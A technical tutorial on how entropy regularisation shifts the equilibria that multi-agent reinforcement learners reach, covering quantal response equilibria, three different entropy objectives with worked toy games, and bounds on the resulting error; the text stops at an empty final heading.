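# How entropy regularisation changes the equilibrium that multi-agent learners reach

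## Background: learning agents, equilibria and the entropy bonus

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical payoff. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus to that payoff that grows with the randomness of the agent's behaviour. When several agents learn at once, the best behaviour for each depends on what the others do, so a bonus that makes one agent more random also changes how the others should respond to it. If the agents settle, they reach an equilibrium of the game that includes the bonus, which may differ from the one the designer intended.

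An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each situation. In multi-agent learning, all the agents adjust their policies at the same time, each towards a higher payoff. They often learn through self-play, training against each other or against copies of themselves. In a zero-sum task, one agent's gain is the other's loss, as in most board games. A cooperative task gives all agents the same payoff, and a mixed-motive (or general-sum) task puts no restriction on how the payoffs relate.

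### A small game and its equilibrium

A game with two agents and two actions is enough to define most of what follows. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a lopsided version of matching pennies. The agent Row gains when the two actions match, and the agent Column gains when they differ. A match on action A counts double. Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

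| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 2, −2 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays B | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No pair of fixed actions is stable. At (A, A), Column gains by switching to B. Row then gains by switching to B too, which makes A better for Column, and once Column switches, Row does better by returning to A. Any stable outcome must therefore involve random play. Let p be the probability that Row plays A and q the probability that Column does. Row's expected payoff is 3q − 1 from A and 1 − 2q from B, and these are equal when q = 0.4. The same calculation for Column gives p = 0.4. At that point neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Row earns 0.2 per round on average and Column loses 0.2. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one such equilibrium, provided that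 agents may randomise.

Trained agents rarely land exactly on an equilibrium, so practitioners need a measure of how far off they are. In an ε-Nash equilibrium no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. Exploitability turns the same idea into a score. For two-agent zero-sum games, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

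exploitability(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ]

where J is the first agent's expected payoff, the maximum runs over all policies π₁′ the first agent could adopt, and the minimum over all policies π₂′ of the second. The score is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In the game above it is 0.25 when both agents play uniformly at random and 1.5 when both always play A.

Conventions for this score differ, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest gain available to any single agent, which gives a score of 3 at (A, A). Another common measure, NashConv, adds up the gains of all agents. None of these is a distance between policies, so, as Garrido-Merchán warns, a pair of policies can have a small ε and still be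 far from every exact equilibrium.

### Entropy and the softmax rule

The entropy of a policy π over a set of actions is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, when all actions are equally likely. For two actions that maximum is 0.693. A 40/60 split still has an entropy of 0.673, and a 90/10 split only 0.325, so the bonus hardly distinguishes between mildly uneven policies and bites mainly on nearly certain ones.

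Suppose the other agents' policies stay fixed for the moment, and write Q(a) for the expected payoff of action a against them. An agent with an entropy bonus of weight τ, the temperature, chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) + τ H(π), subject to Σ π(a) = 1.

Attach a multiplier μ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

Q(a) − τ log π(a) − τ − μ = 0.

Hence log π(a) equals Q(a)/τ minus a constant that is the same for every action. The probabilities must sum to one, and this fixes the constant:

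π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all actions b. This is the softmax rule, also called the logit or Boltzmann rule. The objective is strictly concave, so the solution is the only maximum. Every action keeps some probability, because the slope of the entropy term grows without limit as π(a) approaches zero.

Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another gives π(a)/π(b) = exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/τ), so the policy depends only on payoff differences relative to τ. Adding a constant to all payoffs leaves the policy unchanged, and multiplying them all by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. Whether a temperature of 0.01 is small therefore depends on the scale of the payoffs. If Column plays uniformly at random, action A is worth 0.5 to Row and the other action is worth 0. Row's softmax response plays A with probability 0.62 at τ = 1, 0.92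 at τ = 0.2 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1, while an exact best response always plays A.

### The regularised game and its equilibrium

The others do not stay fixed, of course. When Row moves towards A, Column's values change, Column's softmax response changes with them, and so in turn do Row's values. A quantal response equilibrium, or QRE, is a set of policies at which this stops: each agent's policy is the softmax response to the policies the others are actually playing. For the game above the condition is a pair of equations,

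p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(5q − 2)/τ)) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 5p)/τ)),

since 5q − 2 is the advantage of A over B for Row and 2 − 5p is the same advantage for Column. At τ = 1 the solution is p = 0.489 and q = 0.391. Its exploitability in the original game is about 0.10.

There is a second way to describe the same point. Call the task as intended the original game, and the task with τH(πᵢ) added to each agent i's payoff the regularised game. The softmax response is by construction the best response in the regularised game, so in a one-shot game a QRE is precisely a Nash equilibrium of the regularised game, and Sun and colleagues define it that way. In the two-agent zero-sum case the regularised game is the problem

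max over π₁, min over π₂ of J(π₁, π₂) + τH(π₁) − τH(π₂),

where the second entropy carries a minus sign because the second agent is minimising. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), a paper on recovering payoffs from observed play, notes that this problem has exactly one solution for any τ above zero. Other kinds of game can have several QREs at the same temperature. In tasks that unfold over many steps the definition also depends on whether the agent counts only the current entropy bonus or future ones too.

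Agents that train to convergence at a fixed temperature therefore reach an exact solution of a different game, one whose payoffs include the entropy bonus. More training would not bring them closer to a solution of the original game.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced quantal response equilibrium (QRE) before it was used in machine learning, as a statistical model of human players who make mistakes and expect others to make them too. They proved that such an equilibrium always exists and fitted the model to data from laboratory games. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) recounts that part of the motivation was that people often do not play Nash equilibria. In the centipede game, for example, two players pass a growing prize back and forth until one of them takes it. In every Nash equilibrium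 the first player takes it immediately, but in experiments fewer than one in ten did. QRE still requires beliefs to match behaviour, but players choose better actions more often instead of always choosing the best one, so mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. Economists usually write the rule with a precision λ = 1/τ and estimate λ from data, whereas in machine learning the designer sets it.

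The QRE's limits at high and low temperature follow from the ratio formula. As τ grows, every payoff difference divided by τ shrinks to zero, so all the ratios approach one and each agent's policy approaches uniform random play in any game. As τ falls to zero, so does the probability of any action that remains worse than another. Only best responses keep positive probability in the limit, so any policies that the QREs approach form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the lopsided game, the QRE is already (0.401, 0.399) at τ = 0.01, close to the Nash equilibrium at (0.4, 0.4). In ordinary matching pennies, where both matches have the same payoff, uniform play is both the Nash equilibrium and the QRE at every temperature, so the bonus doesn't change the equilibrium.

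McKelvey and Palfrey showed that as the entropy weight goes to zero, logit equilibria approach only a subset of the Nash equilibria, and that in almost every game the model selects one of them. The result does not guarantee that the selected equilibrium has the highest payoffs.

### Why designers add the bonus

One reason to add an entropy bonus is to encourage exploration. An agent that learns from its own experience collects data only on the actions it tries, so if its policy drops a good action early, it may never discover that the action was good. The bonus keeps the agent trying every action. Sun and colleagues describe it as a guard against agents getting stuck at suboptimal policies that became deterministic too soon. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, go further and don't treat the randomness as an error, because information about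 untried actions has its own value and the entropy term is a way to account for it.

The other reason is specific to games. Without a bonus, agents in a game like the one above tend to cycle, each adapting to a policy that the other is already abandoning. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved this for a broad family of learning rules in continuous time. They showed that in zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every action some probability, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. With discrete steps, the agents can also drift away from equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán ran one such rule, multiplicative weights, on rock-paper-scissors from a start near the uniform equilibrium, and after two thousand steps the agents' total divergence from equilibrium had grown from 0.036 to 1.2.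 Each agent's win rate against its current opponent can stay flat throughout, which looks like convergence on a training chart. In zero-sum games, the average of all the policies played does approach equilibrium, but engineers usually deploy the last policy.

The word "regularized" in that 2017 title needs some care, since the learning rules in question do contain an entropy-like term and cycle anyway. The term there sits in the update rule: the agent adds up all its past payoffs and then smooths its choice. As the total grows, a fixed amount of smoothing counts for less and less. An entropy bonus in the payoffs is there at every step and does not fade. The update that Sun and colleagues study makes the difference visible:

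new π(a) ∝ (old π(a))^(1 − ητ) × exp(η Q(a))

where η is the step size. At τ = 0 this is multiplicative weights, and the policy carries the full weight of everything that ever happened. At a positive τ (with ητ below one) the exponent shrinks the influence of old payoffs geometrically, so the agent gradually forgets.

In the two-action game, in continuous time, the log-odds of each agent's policy change at a rate equal to the current advantage of A over B minus τ times the log-odds. Close to the equilibrium, the advantage term produces a pure rotation and the τ term an inward pull, so the policies spiral in and their distance from the QRE shrinks like e^(−τt). With τ = 0 there is no inward pull and the rotation never ends. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) proves a corresponding result for zero-sum matrix games. With a suitable update,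 the current policy converges at a geometric rate, not just the average policy.

The entropy bonus is less reliable at making learning converge outside zero-sum games. Sun and colleagues gave three agents randomly generated payoffs and found that learning failed to converge when the bonus was absent or negligible. Their general guarantee of convergence requires a temperature above a threshold that rises with the total number of actions, and they acknowledge that QREs at such temperatures are too random to approximate a Nash equilibrium.

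The entropy bonus is now routine in *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. In *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark built on a fighting game, the baselines include PPO with a constant entropy coefficient and PPO with a large coefficient that falls during training. The best evidence that such plain methods work in competitive games comes from Rudolph and colleagues, who made 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, including variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex. Four specialised algorithms, most of them built on older game-theoretic procedures, failed to outperform PPO and two other generic methods. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons underestimated PPO partly because it needs more entropy to do well in these games than is usual with a single agent. The runs do not isolate the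 effect of the bonus, though, because the generic methods also restrict the size of each update.

### Two separate questions

An entropy bonus can change the outcome of training in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can move an equilibrium, as in the lopsided game, where (0.4, 0.4) becomes (0.489, 0.391). When a game has several equilibria, the bonus can also change which one the agents reach.

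A theorem by Leonardos and Piliouras shows that a temporary entropy bonus can change which equilibrium agents reach without displacing the equilibrium itself. They compare agents that explore for a while and then stop with agents that hardly explore at all. In both cases the temperature ends at zero, so no bonus remains to displace the final equilibrium. But the period of exploration can move the agents from one equilibrium's basin of attraction into another's. For any number M, there is a game in which this multiplies every agent's long-run payoff by at least M, and another in which it divides every agent's long-run payoff by at least M, for a substantial set of starting policies.

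How far an equilibrium moves depends on the payoffs and the temperature τ, and one can calculate or at least bound this distance. To predict which equilibrium the agents reach, one also needs to know where they started and how the temperature changed on the way to its final value.

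## First step: find out which entropy objective the code optimises

Researchers call at least three different objectives "entropy regularisation". All three have the same equilibria in a one-shot game, but generally not in a task with several steps, because an action also affects which choices the agent faces later, and the objectives treat the randomness of those later choices differently. The same temperature can reverse an agent's preference under one objective but not under another.

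### Three objectives and their formulas

The agent's current situation is s, and the payoff of a single step is r. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later payoffs count for less. Q^π(s, a) is the total discounted payoff, excluding any entropy bonus, that an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy π while the other agents' policies stay fixed.

PPO and related methods normally use a one-step bonus. They change the policy's parameters in the direction

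E[ Q^π(s, a) ∇log π(a|s) + τ ∇H(π(·|s)) ]

where ∇ is the gradient and the average runs over the situations and actions that occur in play. The first term makes profitable actions more likely. The second makes the policy more random in the situations the agent visited, but gives no credit to the earlier actions that led there. O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, worked out where this update stops when the policy is a plain table of probabilities. At that point Q^π(s, a) − τ log π(a|s) is the same for every action in a given situation, so

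π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q^π(s, a)/τ).

This is the softmax rule again, but the values now depend on how the agent itself will play later.

The maximum-entropy return treats entropy as part of the payoff at every step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a modification of the ordinary return. The agent maximises

E Σ γ^t [ r_t + τ H(π(·|s_t)) ].

Its best policy is a softmax over "soft" values, which include the bonuses still to come:

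Q_soft(s, a) = E[ r + γ V_soft(s′) ], with V_soft(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, b)/τ)

where s′ is the next situation and the sum runs over all actions b. The logarithm comes from the softmax rule, which implies Q_soft(s, b) − τ log π(b|s) = V_soft(s) for every action b. Averaging the left side over the policy gives expected value plus entropy bonus, so V_soft is exactly what the situation is worth to the agent.

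The optimal-value softmax has no bonus in its values. The program computes what each action would be worth if the agent played perfectly from the next step on, and then randomises over those values:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, b) ], and π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a)/τ).

*Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) uses both this rule and a version of the maximum-entropy return for very large populations.

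In a one-shot game there is no next situation. Q^π, Q_soft and Q* all equal the immediate expected payoff, and the three formulas become the single softmax rule that defines a QRE. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, a paper on cooperative tasks in which each agent sees only part of the situation, write out what separates the first two objectives when there are more steps. The gradient of the maximum-entropy return equals the one-step update plus

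τ E Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) Σ_{t′>t} γ^{t′} H(π(·|s_{t′})).

The extra term credits each action with the entropy of all later choices. With only one step, the inner sum is empty, so the term is zero.

Forkel and colleagues also point out that the one-step update is in general not the gradient of any function. An agent trained with it in a multi-step task therefore does not maximise any overall "payoff plus bonus". The closest equivalent is a game in which each decision point is a separate player that receives a bonus only for its own randomness.

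### Ten actions that do nothing

Suppose an agent can choose Stop, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, or Continue, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to a second step with ten actions. All ten give a reward of 0 and end the task, so it makes no difference which one the agent chooses. There is no discounting (γ = 1).

Under the maximum-entropy return, the second step is worth τ log(10 × exp(0)) = τ log 10, or about 2.30τ. Continue is therefore worth 2.30τ and Stop is worth 1, so the agent prefers Continue when τ exceeds 1/log 10, about 0.43. Under the one-step bonus, Continue is worth 0 however randomly the agent plays afterwards. The optimal-value softmax also gives it 0, the maximum of ten zeros. In both cases, Stop is worth 1 more than Continue and is the more probable action at every temperature.

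| Temperature | Probability of Continue: one-step bonus or optimal-value softmax | Probability of Continue: maximum-entropy return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.786 |
| Limit of high τ | 0.5 | 0.909 |

The last row shows that a high temperature does not always make each choice uniform. The maximum-entropy agent spreads its play evenly over the eleven complete paths through the task. Ten of those paths begin with Continue, so the agent chooses Continue first with probability of about 10/11. This happens only when some actions lead to more later choice than others, through either more options or more steps. If every situation offers the same number of actions and the task always lasts equally long, uniform play at each step maximises total entropy.

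The optimal-value softmax and the one-step bonus agreed in the original example, but they differ if one of the ten later actions gives a reward of 2, so that the best plan is to Continue and take that action. At τ = 1, an agent using the optimal-value softmax plays Continue with probability 0.73, because the second step is valued as if the agent were certain to collect the 2. The agent will actually pick that action only 45% of the time. The one-step bonus takes this into account, which lowers the value of Continue to 0.90 and its probability to 0.48. Above τ = 0.91, the agent prefers Stop under this objective. Under the maximum-entropy return, the probability of Continue is 0.86, because the second step's entropy also counts as reward. The one-step bonus can therefore reverse a preference too, but it does so because the agent expects to make mistakes later, rather than because it expects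 a reward for acting randomly.

### When the difference shows in practice

Early evidence from single-agent Atari games suggested that the choice hardly matters. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) compared the "naive" one-step entropy bonus with the "proper" version, which counts future entropy. At τ = 0.01, after 320 million frames, the proper version scored the same or possibly somewhat better.

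Even at a small temperature, the future bonus can still matter if episodes can vary in length. An agent with six actions that plays almost uniformly at τ = 0.01 collects only 0.018 per step, but at γ = 0.99 the discounted sum of these bonuses over an endless episode is about 1.8. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) gives two examples of the bonus discouraging agents from finishing, both using soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm built on the maximum-entropy return. In the paper's simplest task, an agent walks along a chain of five positions and receives a reward of −0.05 per step until it reaches the end. With τ fixed at 0.2, random play earned a bonus of about 0.14 per step, a net gain of 0.09, and the agent hardly ever learned to finish. In one run on a simulated two-legged robot, SAC learned for a while to do the splits and stay in place, which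 kept the episode running and the bonus accumulating.

Yu and colleagues solved the chain problem by removing entropy from the value estimates and keeping it in the policy update. This variant is still a version of SAC, but it has the same stopping condition as the one-step bonus. It performed as well as the original or better on a larger set of control tasks. All of these tests involve one agent, so they establish that the incentive to prolong an episode exists but don't show what happens when several agents respond to it.

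### Future entropy with an opponent

*Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games* (Savas, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2019) extends the maximum-entropy return to two-player zero-sum games with many stages, to find strategies that hold up when the players' model of the environment is wrong. Each player can have a different temperature. The game is solved backwards from the last stage, which is a one-shot regularised game. Its value, including entropy, becomes part of the payoffs of the stage before. The paper proves that such games have a well-defined value, both with a fixed number of stages and with discounting.

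*Blind Inverse Game Theory* uses the same construction with a single temperature. The value of a situation to the first player is

V(s) = expected Q(s, a, b) + τH(π₁(·|s)) − τH(π₂(·|s)),

where Q is the current payoff plus the discounted V of the next situation. The minus sign has consequences that don't arise in a one-shot game. If play reaches a stage where both players have ten dummy actions, the two bonuses cancel. If only the first player has them, the stage is worth τ log 10 to that player and costs the opponent the same amount. Each player thus has a reason to seek situations where it has many options and the opponent has few.

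Programs that train each agent separately often add the agent's own entropy to its return without subtracting the opponent's. In a one-shot game this does not change the equilibrium, because an agent cannot influence the opponent's entropy, but over several steps it can. Both players then gain τ log 10 from a stage with ten dummy actions, so the regularised game is no longer zero-sum and both benefit from prolonging it. Results for the zero-sum version, such as the uniqueness of its equilibrium, do not automatically carry over.

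The term "quantal response equilibrium" (QRE) doesn't tell these cases apart. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* and *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) both use it for the solution with future entropy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, distinguish two other meanings. In a normal-form QRE, each player randomises once over complete plans for the whole game. In an agent QRE, each player applies the softmax rule separately at every decision point, to values without future bonuses. They note that the two generally differ once a game has more than one decision point. The one-step bonus corresponds to the agent QRE, and in experiments their algorithm converged to this equilibrium when it used action values at each decision point. A paper that reports convergence to "the QRE" of a multi-step game therefore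 has to specify which values go into the softmax.

### A higher temperature that strengthens a convention

In cooperative tasks, designers sometimes raise the temperature so that separately trained agents do not settle on incompatible conventions. Forkel and colleagues prove that this works with the one-step bonus, given a high enough temperature and idealised learning. They also construct a game in which it fails with the maximum-entropy return. In this game, two agents choose at the same time and both receive the payoff in the table.

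| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent plays 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent plays 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping the labels of actions 1 and 2 does not change the game. A pair that settles on either action earns 2, but an agent from a "1" pair who meets a partner from a "2" pair earns −2. Action 3 is safe with any partner. If the game has only this round, all three objectives are the same, and a high enough temperature removes the preference for either convention.

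We now add a second round, which takes place only if the first one paid 2. In it, both agents choose among ten dummy actions that pay nothing. The maximum-entropy return counts the entropy of both agents, so reaching this round is worth 2τ log 10, about 4.6τ. At τ = 1, a successful match on action 1 or 2 is therefore worth 6.6 instead of 2. Raising τ strengthens the incentive to play randomly, but the entropy bonus for matching rises in proportion. As τ goes to infinity, the original payoffs stop mattering, but there are still two opposite solutions: each agent plays action 1 with probability 0.98, or each plays action 2 with that probability. Which one a training run reaches depends on where it starts.

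Under the one-step bonus, the dummy round adds nothing to the value of a match, so the agents face the same first-round decision as before. A high temperature again brings every run to the same policy. A designer who reads that high entropy helps coordination and applies that advice to a maximum-entropy algorithm could get the opposite result.

### What to look for in an implementation

The algorithm's name suggests which entropy objective the code optimises but does not guarantee it. SAC normally uses the maximum-entropy return, but Yu and colleagues' variant does not. PPO normally uses the one-step bonus, but *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) cites work by Choe and Kim (2024) that gives PPO a separate estimate of future entropy. Finding out which objective is used requires checking three places in the code.

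The first is the policy loss. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes an agent for a strategy game, gives a typical example:

loss = −J − τH(π) + β × (value loss)

where J is the ordinary policy-gradient term and β weights the error of the value estimates. An entropy term here is compatible with either of the first two objectives. The loss amounts to a one-step bonus only if the returns inside J and the value loss contain nothing but task payoffs.

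The value target, the number that the value estimates learn to predict, decides the matter.

| Objective | Value target for an action |
|---|---|
| One-step bonus | r + γ Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the current policy |
| Maximum-entropy return | r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − τ log π(a′\|s′) ], or a log-sum-exp over the next actions |
| Optimal-value softmax | r + γ max Q(s′, b) |

Some programs add −τ log π to the payoffs before computing returns, which also produces the maximum-entropy return, even if the value code looks ordinary.

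A penalty for distance from the uniform policy differs from an entropy bonus by a constant, τ log n for a choice among n actions. The constant does not affect the one-step update, so the two are equivalent there, but it accumulates with every step in the maximum-entropy return. Cui and Koeppl's formula uses the penalty form, so with a uniform reference policy the ten dummy actions are worth 0 instead of τ log 10. In the Atari experiments of Schulman and colleagues, this constant made a large difference to the scores because a positive bonus at each step encourages longer episodes.

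The temperature in the configuration file may also differ from the τ in the formulas. If the code divides its payoff estimates by their standard deviation, as many PPO programs do, the effective temperature is the configured one multiplied by that standard deviation. With continuous actions, the entropy also depends on where the program measures it. Many policies draw a number from a bell curve and then squeeze it into the permitted range. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) treats measuring entropy before or after that step as a choice that affects the learned policy.

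The last place to check is the return that the program reports. In the first Stop-or-Continue example at τ = 1, the maximum-entropy agent has a return of 2.54 with the bonus included, but its average task payoff is 0.21. An agent that always stops has a return of 1 with or without the bonus. A training curve that includes the bonus would rank these two agents in the wrong order, so the log should record the task payoff separately.

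If the code is hard to follow, you can test it by training on the first of the two small tasks with a constant τ = 1, γ = 1 and payoff scaling switched off. A probability of Continue near 0.79 indicates the maximum-entropy return with a plain entropy bonus. If the probability is near 0.27, you can distinguish the remaining objectives by training on the second task, which has a payoff of 2. There, the probability is about 0.48 for the one-step bonus and 0.73 for the optimal-value softmax.

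## How far the equilibrium moves at a fixed temperature

At an equilibrium of the regularised one-shot game, an agent with n actions can gain at most τ log n in the original game by changing its policy, where τ is the temperature. The proof extends to longer tasks. However, the bound only limits what an agent could gain by deviating. Policies can move much further than τ log n suggests, and so can payoffs in games that are not zero-sum.

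### The basic bound

Take a one-shot game with any number of agents and any payoffs, and suppose the agents have reached a QRE. Let π be one agent's policy and Q(a) the expected payoff of each action against the others. Since π is the best response in the regularised game, no alternative policy π′ does better there:

Σ π′(a) Q(a) + τH(π′) ≤ Σ π(a) Q(a) + τH(π).

In the original game, the agent's gain from switching to π′ is therefore at most τ(H(π) − H(π′)). Entropy is never negative and never exceeds log n, so

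gain ≤ τH(π) ≤ τ log n.

A QRE is thus an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original game, where ε = τ log n and n is the number of actions available to the agent with the most actions. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) proves a similar bound for training that has not quite converged, which adds to ε √2 times the size of the gradient that remains in the agent's regularised payoff.

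With two agents, the sum of their gains is at most τ(log|A₁| + log|A₂|), where agent i has |Aᵢ| actions. In a zero-sum game, this sum of gains is twice the exploitability as Rudolph and colleagues define it. *Breaking $1/\epsilon$ Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves the same bound for quantum games, with the dimension of each player's quantum state in place of the number of actions.

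The softmax rule also gives the exact gain. At a QRE, Q(a) equals τ log π(a) plus a constant, so the best action is also the most probable one, and

gain = τ [ H(π) + log max π(a) ].

If training has converged, the policy and the temperature τ are enough to calculate how much expected payoff the agent gives up by not always choosing its best action. This loss is zero for a uniform policy and approaches zero for a nearly certain one. It is largest when one action is best and the payoffs of all the others are lower by the same amount, which is 1.28τ with two actions and 5.42τ with a thousand.

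| Number of actions | Largest possible gain | Bound τ log n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28τ | 0.69τ |
| 10 | 1.10τ | 2.30τ |
| 1,000 | 4.42τ | 6.91τ |

The bound overstates even the worst case, but only by a constant factor. In *Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization*, Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues (2026) prove that the worst-case sum of gains in two-player zero-sum games grows in proportion to τ(log|A₁| + log|A₂|). Their proof splits the game into two one-player problems.

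### Tasks with many steps

Under the maximum-entropy return, an agent receives a bonus of up to τ log n at every step, so the discounted total is at most τ log n/(1−γ). *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Cen, Chi and colleagues, 2022) uses this to bound the error in two-player zero-sum Markov games, where the next state depends only on the current state and the two players' actions.

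Suppose the first player deviates. Its regularised payoff is the task payoff plus its own entropy bonus minus the opponent's. Only the opponent's bonus can make the deviation look worse than it is in the original game, and by no more than τ log|A₂|/(1−γ). For the second player the limit is τ log|A₁|/(1−γ). Since no deviation pays in the regularised game, the two gains in the original game add up to at most τ(log|A₁| + log|A₂|)/(1−γ). To guarantee a total error of at most ε, Cen and colleagues require

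τ ≤ (1−γ)ε / (2(log|A₁| + log|A₂|)).

The factor of 2 leaves half the allowed error for incomplete training, so policies within ε/2 of equilibrium in the regularised game are within ε of equilibrium in the original one. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games*, rely on this condition when they adjust a game's rewards to steer the players towards a preferred outcome. Their method needs a game with a single equilibrium, which the entropy bonus provides, and the condition keeps that point close to equilibrium in the original game, measured by payoff.

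For example, if each player has ten actions, payoffs lie between 0 and 1 per step, and γ = 0.99, the discounted return can reach 100. Keeping the error to 1, or one percent of that range, requires τ ≤ 0.0011. At γ = 0.999, the same absolute error requires a temperature ten times lower. But the maximum return is now 1000, so an error of one percent is 10, which again requires τ ≤ 0.0011.

The condition assumes the maximum-entropy return, but the one-step bonus used by most PPO programs has a similar guarantee. When training has converged, the best action in each situation beats the policy's average by at most τ log n, for the same reason as in a one-shot game. A deviating agent gains at most this advantage at each step, so its total gain is at most τ log n/(1−γ), whether or not the game is zero-sum. The argument requires the softmax rule to hold in every situation a deviating agent could reach,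 including some that rarely occur in training and on which the agent may have little data.

### The lopsided game at different temperatures

In the game from the background section, Row's payoffs are 2, −1, −1 and 1, and both agents play A with probability 0.4 at the Nash equilibrium. Taking log-odds turns the two QRE conditions into

5q − 2 = τ log(p/(1−p)) and 2 − 5p = τ log(q/(1−q)),

where p and q are again the probabilities that Row and Column play A. Row's gain from deviating is p(2 − 5q) and Column's is q(5p − 2) at all the temperatures below.

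| τ | Row plays A | Column plays A | Row's gain | Column's gain | Sum | Bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.139 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.380 | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.139 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.022 | 0.173 | 0.195 | 1.386 |
| 1.23 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1.710 |

The bound is loose throughout. The actual sum is less than a quarter of the bound at τ = 0.1 and about a seventh of it at τ = 1. If the designer wants to keep the sum below 0.1, the bound allows a temperature of 0.072, and the condition of Cen and colleagues, with no later steps, allows 0.036. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* uses a still more cautious setting for one-shot games, ε/(4(log|A₁| + log|A₂|)), which gives 0.018. The actual sum stays below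 0.1 at any temperature up to about 0.33. Computing the QRE directly is worthwhile for a game small enough to solve, because an unnecessarily low temperature slows training.

The table also shows that a bonus for randomness can make an agent less random. Row moves towards 50/50 as the temperature rises, but Column at first moves away from it, from 0.400 to 0.380. Column's policy makes Row indifferent between its actions at a Nash equilibrium of this game, but at a QRE it must give Row the payoff difference that justifies Row's uneven play. Column's displacement therefore depends on how uneven Row's policy is. At low temperatures the two agents move by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions, about 0.08τ each. As Row approaches 50/50, Column moves back towards its original policy and plays exactly 0.4 again at τ = 1.23, so a designer who checked only Column at that temperature would miss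 the bonus's effect on Row.

Average payoffs would not reveal the problem either. At τ = 1.23, Row earns 0.2 per round, the same as at the Nash equilibrium. But Row's Nash policy guarantees that average against any opponent, whereas with its new policy the average falls to 0 if Column switches to always playing B. At τ = 1, Row earns 0.196 against its training partner and 0.023 against a Column that exploits it.

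Although one agent can become less random, the combined entropy of both cannot fall below its level at any Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. To see why, let v be the value of the original game, which is what the first player earns at a Nash equilibrium (π₁\*, π₂\*). At a QRE (π₁, π₂), the first player has no reason to switch to π₁\*, which guarantees at least v, so

J(π₁, π₂) + τH(π₁) ≥ v + τH(π₁\*).

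The same reasoning for the second player gives J(π₁, π₂) − τH(π₂) ≤ v − τH(π₂\*). Subtracting this inequality from the first and dividing by τ leaves

H(π₁) + H(π₂) ≥ H(π₁\*) + H(π₂\*).

In the lopsided game at τ = 1, the combined entropy is 1.362, compared with 1.346 at the Nash equilibrium.

This inequality also shows that when a two-player zero-sum game has many Nash equilibria, the QRE approaches the one with the highest combined entropy as τ falls to zero. The QRE is unique at any positive temperature. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) extends this uniqueness result to networks of agents that play pairwise games with their neighbours, where all payoffs together sum to zero. Without regularisation, these games may also have several Nash equilibria.

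### Payoff error and policy error

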